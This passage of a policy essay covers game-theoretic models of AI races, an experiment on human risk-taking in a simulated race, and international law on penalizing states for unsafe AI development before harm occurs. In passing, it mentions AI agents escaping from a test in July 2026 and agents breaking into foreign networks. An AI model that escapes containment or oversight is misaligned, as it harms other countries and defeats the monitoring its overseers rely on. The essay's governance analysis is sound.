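*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a well-known early model of an AI race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winning team's AI avoids disaster with a probability equal to the team's safety level. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if any team causes one. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 minus the team's enmity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it minds losing.

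When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader chose a higher level, the second team would do better to cut its own safety and overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the winner's AI is 30% likely to avoid disaster. Halving the enmity raises this to 60%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can increase the danger.

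Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. One reason is that a team that discovers it is in a very close race gives up almost all safety, and a team that discovers an enormous lead can't make up for this because it can't be more than completely safe. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied the role of information in races between states. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, count it among the models in which uncertainty, information and competition can lead states to deploy risky technology or invest too little in safety. Inspectors who judge a developer's care will also learn how capable its models are. If Armstrong and colleagues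 are right, inspectors should publish their judgment of a state's care but keep what they learn about its capabilities confidential.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team cannot wait until it understands the technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that can wait. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or hold off. Its knowledge has three levels and grows at random. At the highest level, the technology is perfectly safe and certain to work. Below that level, deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chances of winning but raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. Both states consider a disaster worse than losing.

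In this model, more enmity never makes the race safer, but the effect of a close race depends on the state that is behind. A laggard with little chance of winning, or only moderate enmity, waits until it has caught up before it gambles, so the race becomes more dangerous as the gap closes. A laggard with strong enmity gambles at once if its weaker technology might still win. That race becomes safer if the laggard catches up, because it can then achieve the same performance with better-understood technology. Stafford and colleagues compare such a laggard to a runner who can win only by cutting a corner of the track.

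They also find that a safer technology can lead to more disasters. In one of their numerical cases, with low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold back. Above 20%, the leader can too. Reducing the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy versions they would otherwise have held back, and the overall risk of disaster could rise.

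A risk charge could discourage deployment just as a higher chance of disaster does, without causing any disasters. But the charge would have to depend on the version a state actually runs. If assessors lowered a state's charge because its containment had improved, and the state then used the improvement to run much more dangerous agents, they should raise it again.

### Sanctions that slow unsafe developers

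None of these models includes outsiders who penalize carelessness. The closest work to the proposal is a pair of studies by The Anh Han and colleagues, who added sanctions to a simulated race. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models two teams developing AI over many rounds. A safe team pays a cost each round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe team pays nothing and moves faster, for example at 1.5. The teams share a small income each round in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize. A winner that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose all its gains.

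The simulation has a population of 100 teams that meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing better. Its results fall into three zones, depending on the probability of disaster for a team that is always unsafe. With an unsafe speed of 1.5, the boundaries are at about 33% and 78%:

| Probability of disaster | Best for the teams as a group | What teams come to do without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
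| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

The lower boundary is the point at which the extra speed no longer makes up for the risk. Two unsafe teams reach the prize 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones but keep it only if they avoid disaster, so they do better than two safe teams if 1.5 times their chance of avoiding disaster exceeds 1. The upper boundary is much higher because an unsafe team takes the entire prize from a safe one. In the dilemma zone between the boundaries, each team therefore has an incentive to be unsafe even though all would be better off safe. Copying the rival's last move, which sustains cooperation in many repeated games, does not help here.

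Han and colleagues then added teams that are always safe and slow down any rival they have seen being unsafe. Sanctioning also slows the team that does it. In the real world, a sanction might be refusing to collaborate with the offender or reporting it to the authorities. These sanctions reduced unsafe development in the dilemma zone considerably, especially when they slowed the sanctioning team little and the offender a lot. Strong sanctions helped even when they slowed both teams equally. If they stopped both teams completely, sanctioning had the advantage over unsafe development throughout the zone, because the unsafe team could no longer reach the prize. Han and colleagues contrast this with ordinary social dilemmas, where punishment promotes cooperation only if it hurts the offender much more than the punisher.

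In the low-risk zone, effective sanctions did harm by suppressing unsafe development that would have left everyone better off. This happened because a team that could slow its rivals with little loss to itself beat them even when their risk-taking was worthwhile. The higher charge in the two-state example could do similar harm if other countries applied it where there is no race. Suppose a state without a close rival could use lean development to bring forward benefits worth 7 and save 3 on care. The total of 10 exceeds the extra expected harm of 9, so the world would gain slightly. A risk charge would let the state go ahead, but a charge difference of 12 would stop it.

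Han and colleagues also tried rewards, in which safe teams speed up other safe teams. Rewards usually reduced unsafe development in the dilemma zone less than sanctions did, but they did not suppress worthwhile risk-taking in the low-risk zone. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and sanctions when it is clear early on that the danger is high.

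The follow-up study tests a way to avoid punishing worthwhile risks without having to know how large they are. In Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, the two teams can first agree to be safe. Only a team that breaks such an agreement faces a sanction, and a team that refuses to commit may be as unsafe as it likes. The simulation has five types of team:

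- teams that commit, keep their word and punish partners who don't;
- teams that commit and keep their word but leave punishment to others;
- teams that commit and cheat;
- teams that refuse to commit and are unsafe;
- teams that refuse to commit but are safe anyway.

In the low-risk zone, teams that openly refused to commit came to dominate, so sanctions no longer held back useful risk-taking. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, teams that committed and punished cheats did best. At higher risks, most teams acted safely without any commitment. Results were similar when an outside institution imposed the sanctions. Han and colleagues suggest the European Union or the United Nations for this role. Some cheats survived when sanctions were weak relative to their cost.

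In the dilemma zone, a team gains nothing by refusing to commit, because teams willing to commit act safely only toward partners who have also committed. A team that stays out therefore faces an unsafe rival. The same logic applies in the two-state example. If a state refuses to join an agreement and its rival responds with lean development, both get −10, whereas both get −5 if they join and accept the higher charge.

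But this solution works because a disaster in both studies hurts only the team that took the risk, so two teams that openly refuse precautions can be left alone. That assumption does not fit AI crossings, since two states that refuse precautions may expose every other country to a crossing without its consent. Sanctions limited to states that have made a commitment could keep two willing rivals careful, but they would not protect other countries from a state that makes no commitment.

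### How people behaved in an experimental race

In a study published in July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han tested a race of this kind on people. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

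Only the winner of a race risked a setback, which would wipe out all their earnings from that race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers preregistered two predictions: that people would choose Unsafe less often with a 90% maximum than with 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, and 64% of the time in the 10% group, which the researchers added later.

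The results in the paper's title come from a later, exploratory analysis. People reacted most clearly to what their rival had just done. Among those who had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had chosen Unsafe in that round. In a separate analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the odds were about 1.3 times as high, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

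Falling behind had a weaker effect. When both players had just chosen Safe, each further step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%. This estimate was barely significant (p = 0.048) in a statistical model that controlled for a player's first choice, and not significant (p = 0.113) in one that did not. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, each further step behind slightly lowered the estimated odds. The experiment is suggestive evidence that laggards take more risks, but it is much less conclusive than the paper's title implies. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these associations do not show what caused the choices.

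The failed prediction may be just as relevant to penalties, because a setback resembles a crossing penalty. The player loses a great deal, with a probability that depends on earlier carelessness. Raising the maximum probability from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference. The design helps explain why people kept taking risks. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize, and it carried only a 10% risk of a setback even in the 90% group. Choosing Unsafe once was worth about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe.

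A risk charge could have the same weakness in a very close race. A state that took slightly less care would pay only slightly more, but the time saved might decide who wins. A fine for any breach of a fixed standard would work better in such cases because it would not be lower for a small breach.

People who played for a few pounds over 20 minutes, and endangered only themselves, are weak evidence of how governments would behave. Still, the players reacted to a rival's choice as one would expect if each side feared that the other would get ahead, which suggests that one careless state could make others careless too. By the same reasoning, a penalty that kept one state careful might also make its rival more careful, if the rival could see the change.

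### Leaders, laggards and one-sided penalties

In the two-state example, both rivals start level. If one were instead behind, and catching up were worth 15 to it, it would gain 18 from lean development. A charge difference of 12 would not deter it, though it would deter a leader that stood to gain only 8. If the state that is behind is also poorer, a given sum hurts it more, but that may not offset its larger gain from lean development.

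Other countries could charge the laggard more than the leader for the same practices, but the laggard would see this as a scheme to keep it in second place. Salib warns that China would not agree to a deal on the pace of AI that left it there permanently. Making care more attractive may be easier. If the leader offered a careful laggard help worth 7, such as safety tools or access to its models, the laggard would gain only 11 by choosing lean development over careful development, and the same charge difference of 12 would be enough to deter both. Han and colleagues' rewards work this way, since safe teams speed up other safe teams. However, the leader would give up some of its lead, and in Stafford and colleagues' model a laggard once too weak to gamble can become dangerous as it catches up.

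A leader with a comfortable margin needs less persuading to be careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a bigger lead allows more safety. Governments could ask the leader to use some of its lead to be more careful, but not all of it if the laggard remained careless, because the leader would eventually have to cut corners too.

Penalizing only one of two rivals can change who wins. Suppose other countries can impose the higher charge on one state but not on the other. The charged state chooses careful development and gets −22, while its rival stays lean and gets 7. Without any charge, each would get −10, so accepting the charge leaves the more careful state 12 worse off. The chance of at least one crossing in a round falls from about 4% to 2.2%, but it would fall to 0.4% if both states were careful.

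A state that is charged alone will resist the charge or try to evade it. Its complaint would be reasonable, and if its government already suspects rivals of using safety as a pretext, it would take the charge as confirmation. Charging both states avoids this. If both are careful, each gets −5 instead of the −10 it started with, so two rivals could both want to be subject to the same penalty. Each would want proof that the other was actually paying.

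### Paying money and losing time

A monetary charge leaves the winner of the race with its advantage, so the charge has to exceed the advantage plus the savings on care. A penalty that slows the offender reduces the advantage itself. If other countries delay a lean developer just enough to cancel the time it saved, lean development gains only 3, and the ordinary risk charge is sufficient again. If the delay puts the lean developer behind, so that a careful rival wins the 8 from it, lean development becomes worse by 5 even without a charge. Restrictions on advanced chips could cause such a delay.

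Han and colleagues' simulations suggest the same. Their results did not change when unsafe teams were sometimes caught and lost their income for that round. With the numbers they used, an unsafe team earned at most 2.4 in a round, while the prize averaged 100 for each round of the race, so losing a round's income hardly mattered. Of the penalties they tested, only those that changed a team's speed influenced what teams did. A very large fine could also have worked, but they did not test one.

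A delay is also harder to undo than a fine, because other countries can refund money if the assessors were wrong but can't give a state back six months in a race. In the example, a careful state delayed by mistake could permanently lose 8 to its rival.

Delays also give rivals a reason to make false accusations. If a finding of lean development puts a competitor behind, the accusing state gains 8, whereas it gains nothing from a payment into an international fund. Han and colleagues note that a developer might slow down competitors for selfish reasons, for instance with cyberattacks. Governments would therefore need assessors who are independent of both rivals even more when the penalty is a delay than when it is a charge.

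A delay can also make the race more dangerous if it slows the leader. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the winner's AI has a 60% chance of avoiding disaster. Slowing the leader until the lead shrinks to 0.2 lowers this chance to 40%, while slowing the laggard until the lead grows to 0.4 raises it to 80%. Stafford and colleagues consider whether other countries should try to widen or narrow the gap between great powers. They think it may be better to reduce hostility, or to use incentives and penalties to dissuade both sides from deploying a particularly risky technology.

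### Whether restraint is already rational

All this assumes that states want to race. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is already the rational choice for both the United States and China. If so, governments might need only small penalties, or none.

Other analysts start from the opposite view. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, begins by modeling the two countries' race as a prisoner's dilemma played once. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is that each country sabotages the other. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that states will race even toward a technology they know to be unsafe, because everyone shares the risk of ruin while only the winner gets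 the prize. But a state still suffers its own share of a disaster, and it can ignore that share only if its own care would make little difference to the risk.

The two-state example leaves out harm that a state's own developers do at home. If a crossing would do more than 611 in harm to the responsible state, careful development would be its best choice even without a penalty, because reducing the risk by 1.8 percentage points would be worth more than the 11 it gives up. A severe crossing could plausibly do that much harm to a large economy. Martin and Kelly's conclusion therefore holds if governments expect disasters on this scale and believe the estimates of risk. But if ministers put the chance of a crossing under lean development at only 0.5%, the harm at home would have to exceed about 3,700.

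Restraint may also be rational if the other side shows it too. In an essay in Fortune (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong compare AI competition to a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Each does best by hunting the stag if the other does too, and by hunting rabbits otherwise, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses nuclear weapons to illustrate how a stag hunt differs from a prisoner's dilemma. Building them can be a prisoner's dilemma if a country that builds them alone can take more from its rival than they cost. Under a few assumptions, using them is a stag hunt, because each side prefers peace as long as the other does not attack.

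Lean development in the two-state example resembles building the weapons, since a state profits by doing it alone. But a risk charge can turn the race into a stag hunt if states fear falling behind more than they value getting ahead. Suppose a lead is worth only 2 to the state that wins it, while the other still loses 8. A state then gains 5 from lean development against a careful rival and 11 against a lean one. A charge difference of 9 outweighs the first gain but not the second, so each state will be careful if it expects the other to be.

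How confident a state must be that its rival is careful depends on the difference in penalties. With a difference of 9, a state does better by developing carefully if it thinks the chance that its rival is careful is above about 33%. With a difference of 6, that chance must be above 83%. Above 11, the state does not need to trust its rival at all. Better verification can therefore make up for a smaller penalty, and a larger penalty can make up for poor verification. In Wagman's essay on the two countries, restraint is similarly rational only if each is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

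*The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues that a pause can serve a state's own interest under specific conditions. It treats whether those conditions exist today as a separate question.

One such condition could be that the race has many rounds. In the original figures, a lead is worth 8 to both sides. If each state stays careful until the other is lean, and is lean from then on, a state that breaks the truce gains 11 at once and loses 6 in every later round. It does better to stay careful if it thinks there is at least a 65% chance of another round each time. With the ordinary risk charge of 1 and 10, a state that breaks the truce gains only 2 and loses 15 in every later round, so a 12% chance is enough. A charge too small to keep two rivals careful in a single round could therefore still do so over many rounds.

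The threat of retaliation works only if each state can see what the other is doing and no single round can settle the race. Han and colleagues found that copying a rival's behavior did not help when a large prize went to whoever finished first. If a government believes that cutting safety work for one round could win it a permanent lead, the threat of later retaliation does little to deter it, and a penalty would have to outweigh the whole value of that lead.

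## Whether international law allows a penalty before any harm

A government facing a penalty of $10 billion or more will argue that other states have no right to impose it. The argument matters even though no international police force would stop them, because a state that imposes an unlawful penalty may owe redress itself, and its allies will be less willing to join in. Whether states may lawfully penalize unsafe practices before any crossing depends mainly on the penalized state's obligations.

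### Making an effort and guaranteeing a result

International lawyers distinguish obligations of result, which are duties to bring about or avoid a stated outcome, from obligations of conduct, which are duties to act in a certain way. If a state promised that no AI agent on its territory would ever break into a foreign network, it would take on an obligation of result and breach it at the first break-in, however careful it had been. A promise to make developers monitor their agents, and to enforce that rule, would be an obligation of conduct.

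A due diligence obligation is a duty to make proper efforts to prevent harm, not to guarantee that none will occur. The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, recognized an early form of it in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. It held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. In its *Pulp Mills* judgment, the International Court of Justice (2010) traced the duty to prevent environmental damage abroad to the same idea. It described diligence as adopting suitable rules, enforcing them with some vigilance, and monitoring both public and private operators.

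The most detailed guidance is the *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles cover lawful activities that could do significant harm in other countries. If private companies carry out such an activity, the state's job is to set up and apply a regulatory framework. Companies must get the state's permission beforehand, and again before a major change such as the large-scale use of new technology. The state must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad.

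The articles suit a penalty on risk in two ways. The commission defines risk as the combined effect of an accident's probability and the size of the harm, which is very close to the quantity a risk charge is based on, and it expressly includes a low probability of disaster. It also expects more care from a state as the hazard increases, and more from a rich state than from a poor one.

A government cannot easily plead ignorance of a risk. The commission judges risk by what a properly informed observer would have known, and holds that states have a continuing duty to find out which activities on their territory are dangerous. A government also cannot rely on the weakness of its own laws. The commission cites the *Alabama* arbitration, which concerned a warship built in Britain for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Britain proposed judging diligence by the care governments ordinarily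 take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators objected that this overlooked a neutral state's duty to amend inadequate laws. By the same reasoning, the United States could not answer a complaint about the Hugging Face attack merely by showing that American law did not require OpenAI to monitor its tests.

Under a due diligence obligation, a careful state that suffers a crossing has done nothing unlawful, so the law does not unfairly punish it for bad luck. It is much less clear how the law treats a careless state that has avoided a crossing only by luck.

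### A duty to prevent something that never happens

The main obstacle to penalizing unsafe AI development practices before any harm occurs is the International Court of Justice's 2007 judgment in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro*, known as the Bosnian Genocide judgment. The court held that once a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide, it must use the means reasonably available to it to prevent it. Serbia breached this duty by doing nothing to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica in July 1995. But the court also held that a state breaches the duty only if genocide takes place, so the same inaction would not have been a breach if the massacre had not happened.

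The court took this from a general rule in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), under which a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event when the event occurs. The judges cautioned that they were not stating the law for every treaty that includes a duty to prevent something. A lawyer could therefore argue that AI is different, but would have to argue against both the commission's general rule and the judgment.

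Suppose that governments agreed on a red line and promised only to prevent crossings. In the running example, a state that allows lean development would then breach its promise in 2% of rounds. In the rest it would have done nothing unlawful, even though each round exposed other countries to an expected $10 billion of harm. A penalty that depended on a breach would be a crossing penalty that applied only to careless states, and it would have to exceed $150 billion, or $550 billion with a rival. Other countries can't impose penalties that large, so a general duty to prevent crossings would bring back the problem that practice penalties are meant to solve.

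### Breaches without damage

The court has been much more willing to find a breach without harm when a state skipped a specific step. The *Pulp Mills* dispute arose under a 1975 treaty between Argentina and Uruguay on the river between them. A state planning works that might affect the river had to inform a joint commission, which had 30 days to judge whether the plan might do significant damage. If the commission found that it might, or could not decide, the state had to notify its neighbor, which had 180 days to respond.

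The International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had breached its duties to inform and to notify when it approved two pulp mills. Uruguay gave initial environmental approval to one mill in October 2003 and to the other in February 2005, without giving the river commission the information the commission had repeatedly requested. It sent Argentina the environmental assessments only after granting the approvals. The finding covered the first mill even though the company behind it later abandoned the site and the mill never discharged anything into the river.

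Uruguay argued that the companies themselves had told the river commission about their plans. The court replied that information from companies could not substitute for information from the government. If an AI treaty required states to report dangerous tests, a developer's blog post would presumably not be enough.

The court held that states answer separately for breaching the procedures and for breaching the duty to protect the river, though it saw a link between the two. It rejected Argentina's argument that a breach of the first automatically meant a breach of the second. Argentina also failed to prove that Uruguay had breached its duty to prevent pollution. *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River* (Cariboni, 2010) quotes the court's finding of "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had failed to act with due diligence. A country that accused a rival of careless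 AI development would face the same burden of proof with less access to evidence than Argentina, which could at least take samples of the water.

In 2015 the court reached a similar result about a road that Costa Rica had built along the San Juan River, near Nicaragua. It found that Costa Rica had breached its obligation to assess the environmental impact but no substantive environmental obligation (International Court of Justice, *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area*, 2015). In a joined case, the court found that Nicaragua's dredging of the river breached neither kind of obligation.

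The Costa Rican case goes further than *Pulp Mills* in one respect, because the duty to assess the road's impact came from general international law, which binds states without a treaty. If the rule extends beyond the environment, a government might already have to assess the risk to other countries before it lets a developer run dangerous agents. Judge Joan Donoghue wrote in a separate opinion that a state can be responsible for failing to exercise due diligence while planning a project, even if nobody has suffered material damage. This is close to the principle needed to penalize unsafe practices, but it was one judge's view and not the court's ruling.

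The winners in these cases received very little, because the court treated its own finding of a breach as sufficient redress, which lawyers call satisfaction. Maljean-Dubois and Richard, in *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, criticize the court for artificially separating procedural from substantive duties in *Pulp Mills*, partly because this ruled out any other compensation. The prospect of being found in breach would hardly sway a government deciding whether to spend $3 billion on care. These cases show that a state can act unlawfully before any harm occurs, but they don't provide a penalty for doing so.

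In July 2025 the court addressed due diligence again in an advisory opinion on climate change. Advisory opinions are influential but not binding. The court held that states must meet a stringent standard because the threat is so serious, and that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions. It also said that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act whether or not the act causes damage, though proof of damage matters when the court decides on compensation. It held that states owe their main climate duties to the international community as a whole, so a country can demand that another stop a breach even if it has not suffered special harm.

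Each of these points would help a state that wanted to object to unsafe AI development in another country. But that country must still have committed a wrongful act, and the opinion did not settle whether a state can breach a duty to prevent harm before any harm occurs. The judges had little need to decide that, since climate change is already doing damage.

### What due diligence would require for AI

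International lawyers have only begun to apply these rules to AI. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that technology leaders' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh, a Yale law professor, has held prominent posts in the US State Department. According to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, he spoke about AI and human rights in November 2025. At the time, the Oxford Process, a group of international lawyers, was planning to take up the subject.

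*Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article by staff of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, says that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents. On this view, the duty covers both malfunctions and misuse, and it protects people, companies and governments abroad. "Arguably" is justified because governments have long disagreed about whether this duty, known as due diligence, is binding in cyberspace. France and the Netherlands have said that it is, while Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule.

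The commission's articles on prevention may not cover many AI crossings, because they apply only to activities that do harm through their physical consequences. In the commission's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the danger that the weapons will explode by accident, but not the possibility that someone will use them in a war. A crossing that no government chose resembles the accident more than the war. But an agent that copies private data does nothing physical in the ordinary sense. A state would have a better case under the articles if the danger were that agents would shut down a power grid.

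The essay in Just Security describes another gap. States are usually responsible for foreseeable harm, but AI agents may act in ways nobody predicted. That is a good defense for a government surprised by an entirely new kind of failure, but a poor one for failures like the one in July 2026. Since then, every government has known that agents can escape from a test, even if nobody can foresee the exact route.

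A more serious objection is that due diligence has no agreed content for AI. In *Pulp Mills*, the court could compare Uruguay's conduct with water-quality standards the two countries had adopted together, and the treaty also referred to the guidelines of international technical bodies. The International Law Commission treats accepted international standards as a necessary reference point for judging a state's measures. The international AI principles mentioned in the *Just Security* essay, from UNESCO, the OECD and the G7, call for things such as transparency, safety and security. A government could endorse all of them and still let its developers run dangerous agents unmonitored. Two rival governments could also disagree in good faith about what proper care requires, and each could accuse the other of negligence.

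Luo (2026) tries to supply some of the missing content through rules for the companies that rent out computing power. These companies can identify their customers, keep records, monitor some uses and cut off access. Luo proposes that the state regulate them more strictly as the likely harm, their knowledge of it and their control over it increase. The state would still hold the duty under international law. Such rules would help a government find out who is running large AI systems, but would be of little use for checking whether a developer's staff respond properly to an alert.

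The objection is weaker for gross neglect. The commission expects a state to have a legal system and an administration able to control and monitor hazardous activities. A government that had no system for authorizing dangerous AI development and did not try to inspect it would fall short under almost any view of proper care. The White House Accord, which is voluntary, would not fill this gap. But a charge that depends on distinguishing a 0.2% risk from a 2% risk needs far more agreement on proper care than a complaint about having no rules.

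### Unfriendly acts, countermeasures and trade law

Other governments can sometimes penalize a state that has not breached any obligation. The International Law Commission's (2001) commentary on countermeasures distinguishes them from retorsion, which means unfriendly acts that break no obligation. Examples include restricting diplomatic contacts, withdrawing voluntary aid and some kinds of embargo. A state may do these things for any reason, including a belief that another state's AI developers are careless. It can scale them to the risk, and it doesn't need a tribunal's permission. But two states with many treaties between them have given up many of their most effective options. For example, a state can withhold safety research that it was sharing voluntarily, but not goods that it has agreed to sell.

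A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation, which a state may take in response to another state's breach. Its purpose must be to induce compliance, not to punish. Under the International Law Commission's conditions, the injured state must first demand that the other comply and offer to negotiate. Countermeasures cannot involve force, and they must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. They must end once the other state has stopped the breach and made reparation.

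This last condition makes countermeasures a poor substitute for a fine, because they can give a state a reason to end unsafe practices but little reason not to start them. A careless state could save $3 billion a round until others noticed, then comply, and the countermeasures would have to stop. The state would owe reparation for its earlier conduct, but if no crossing had occurred, that might mean little more than an apology.

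Proportionality also limits the size of countermeasures. In the running example, lean development adds $9 billion to the expected harm to others. A countermeasure that costs the offender about that much might be defensible, though a court could object that nobody has been harmed yet. One that costs $100 billion would be very hard to defend. If the offender has a rival in the race, even $9 billion would be too small. Countermeasures should also be reversible, which favors withholding money or trade over slowing down a state's AI development.

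A state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If there was no breach, the state has itself acted unlawfully, even if it sincerely believed there was one. Suppose, as before, that assessors catch 60% of lean states and wrongly accuse 10% of careful ones. If nine states in ten are careful, 60% of the accused will be careful, and most countermeasures based on these findings would be unlawful. Assessors would need to be much more accurate, or a tribunal would need to confirm their findings before states acted on them.

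It is also unclear which states could respond. The commission's rules on countermeasures are for injured states, and it calls action by other states controversial. Before a crossing, few countries could show that they had been injured. A careful rival might be an exception, since it falls behind in the race whenever the other side skips precautions. Its most natural response would be to abandon its own precautions, which would be the worst response for everyone else. The commission does not require a state to suspend the same obligation that the other state breached, and countermeasures cannot excuse a breach of duties owed to third countries.

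Penalties that affect trade must also satisfy the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), to which both the United States and China belong. Members have promised to keep tariffs below agreed ceilings, not to discriminate between members and, with exceptions, not to block imports or exports. The International Law Commission notes that the WTO requires a state to get authorization before it retaliates for a proven breach. That authorization is only for breaches of WTO rules, so it would not cover a breach of an AI agreement. Mexico taxed certain soft drinks partly to press the United States to honor a separate trade agreement. In 2006 the WTO's appeals body rejected Mexico's defense that the tax secured compliance with that agreement.

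The security exception gives states more room to impose a penalty before any harm. It lets a WTO member take action that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations." In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine decided that panels may check whether such an emergency exists, so a state cannot simply declare one. In 2022 another panel rejected the United States' security defense of its steel and aluminum tariffs because it found no such emergency. Routine lean development that has hurt nobody would be hard to present as an emergency between states, though a series of near misses would make a stronger case. In practice these rulings restrain powerful states only loosely, because the WTO has lacked a functioning appeals body since late 2019. A state that loses before a panel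 can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved, as the United States did over its tariffs.

The United Nations Security Council could avoid most of these problems. It can order measures against a state whose conduct threatens international peace, without first finding that the state has broken any treaty. But the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so it is unlikely to act against either of them.

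### Writing the practices and the penalty into a treaty

Governments could remove much of the legal difficulty by listing the practices they expect. Suppose a treaty requires each state to stop its developers from testing dangerous agents on servers with a route to the internet, to make them monitor tests of these agents, and to notify the other parties before large training runs. A state that allowed unmonitored tests would be in breach on the day they began, whatever the agents did. In the running example, lean development would be unlawful in every round instead of one in fifty, so a fine well below the $100 billion limit could be enough.

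Much depends on how the duty is worded. A duty to "prevent dangerous escapes" would again be subject to the rule from the Bosnian Genocide judgment, and a duty to take "appropriate containment measures" would reopen the dispute about proper care. A duty to keep test servers disconnected from the internet leaves much less to argue about.

Lists also go out of date. The International Law Commission considered attaching a list of dangerous activities to its articles on prevention but decided against it, partly because new technology would soon make the list incomplete. It added that the danger usually depends on how people carry out an activity. Argentina and Uruguay dealt with a similar problem by letting their river commission write detailed standards, which it first adopted in 1984 and has amended since. An AI treaty could create a similar body, but the river commission can decide only when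 both countries agree. Under that rule, rival countries could each block any AI standard that would slow them down.

The treaty could also set the penalty. The commission's rules on countermeasures apply only where states have not agreed otherwise, so the parties could accept fixed fines that remain due after the offender reforms. They could also agree not to challenge these penalties under trade law and name a tribunal to decide whether a breach had occurred. These terms would bind only the states that joined.

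A risk charge need not depend on a breach. The parties could agree to pay a yearly contribution based on the assessors' ratings. Lean development would be lawful but expensive, and a state would break the treaty only by failing to pay, which is much easier to prove than carelessness. If a state refused to pay, other parties could take countermeasures to recover the debt. They could continue these even after the state's practices improved, because the money would still be due. The state could still dispute its rating, but a tribunal would have to decide only whether the assessors had followed the agreed method, not what international law requires of AI developers everywhere.

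## Existing regimes that penalize states for weak safety oversight

A treaty that penalized states for unsafe AI development would be new, but governments already penalize each other for poor supervision of private companies in banking, aviation and shipping. In all three fields, a state can incur the penalty before a disaster occurs.

### Money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 founded it in 1989, and its 40 members now include China, India and Saudi Arabia. Regional partner bodies apply its standards to most other countries.

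According to the Institute for Financial Integrity's *Understanding the FATF* (2026), a FATF evaluation of a country takes more than a year. Assessors compare the country's laws with FATF's 40 recommendations and grade the country on each, from compliant to non-compliant. They then spend two weeks interviewing officials and companies, and judge how far the country achieves 11 outcomes, such as supervising banks properly and confiscating criminal property. The assessors work for FATF, one of its regional partners, the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund.

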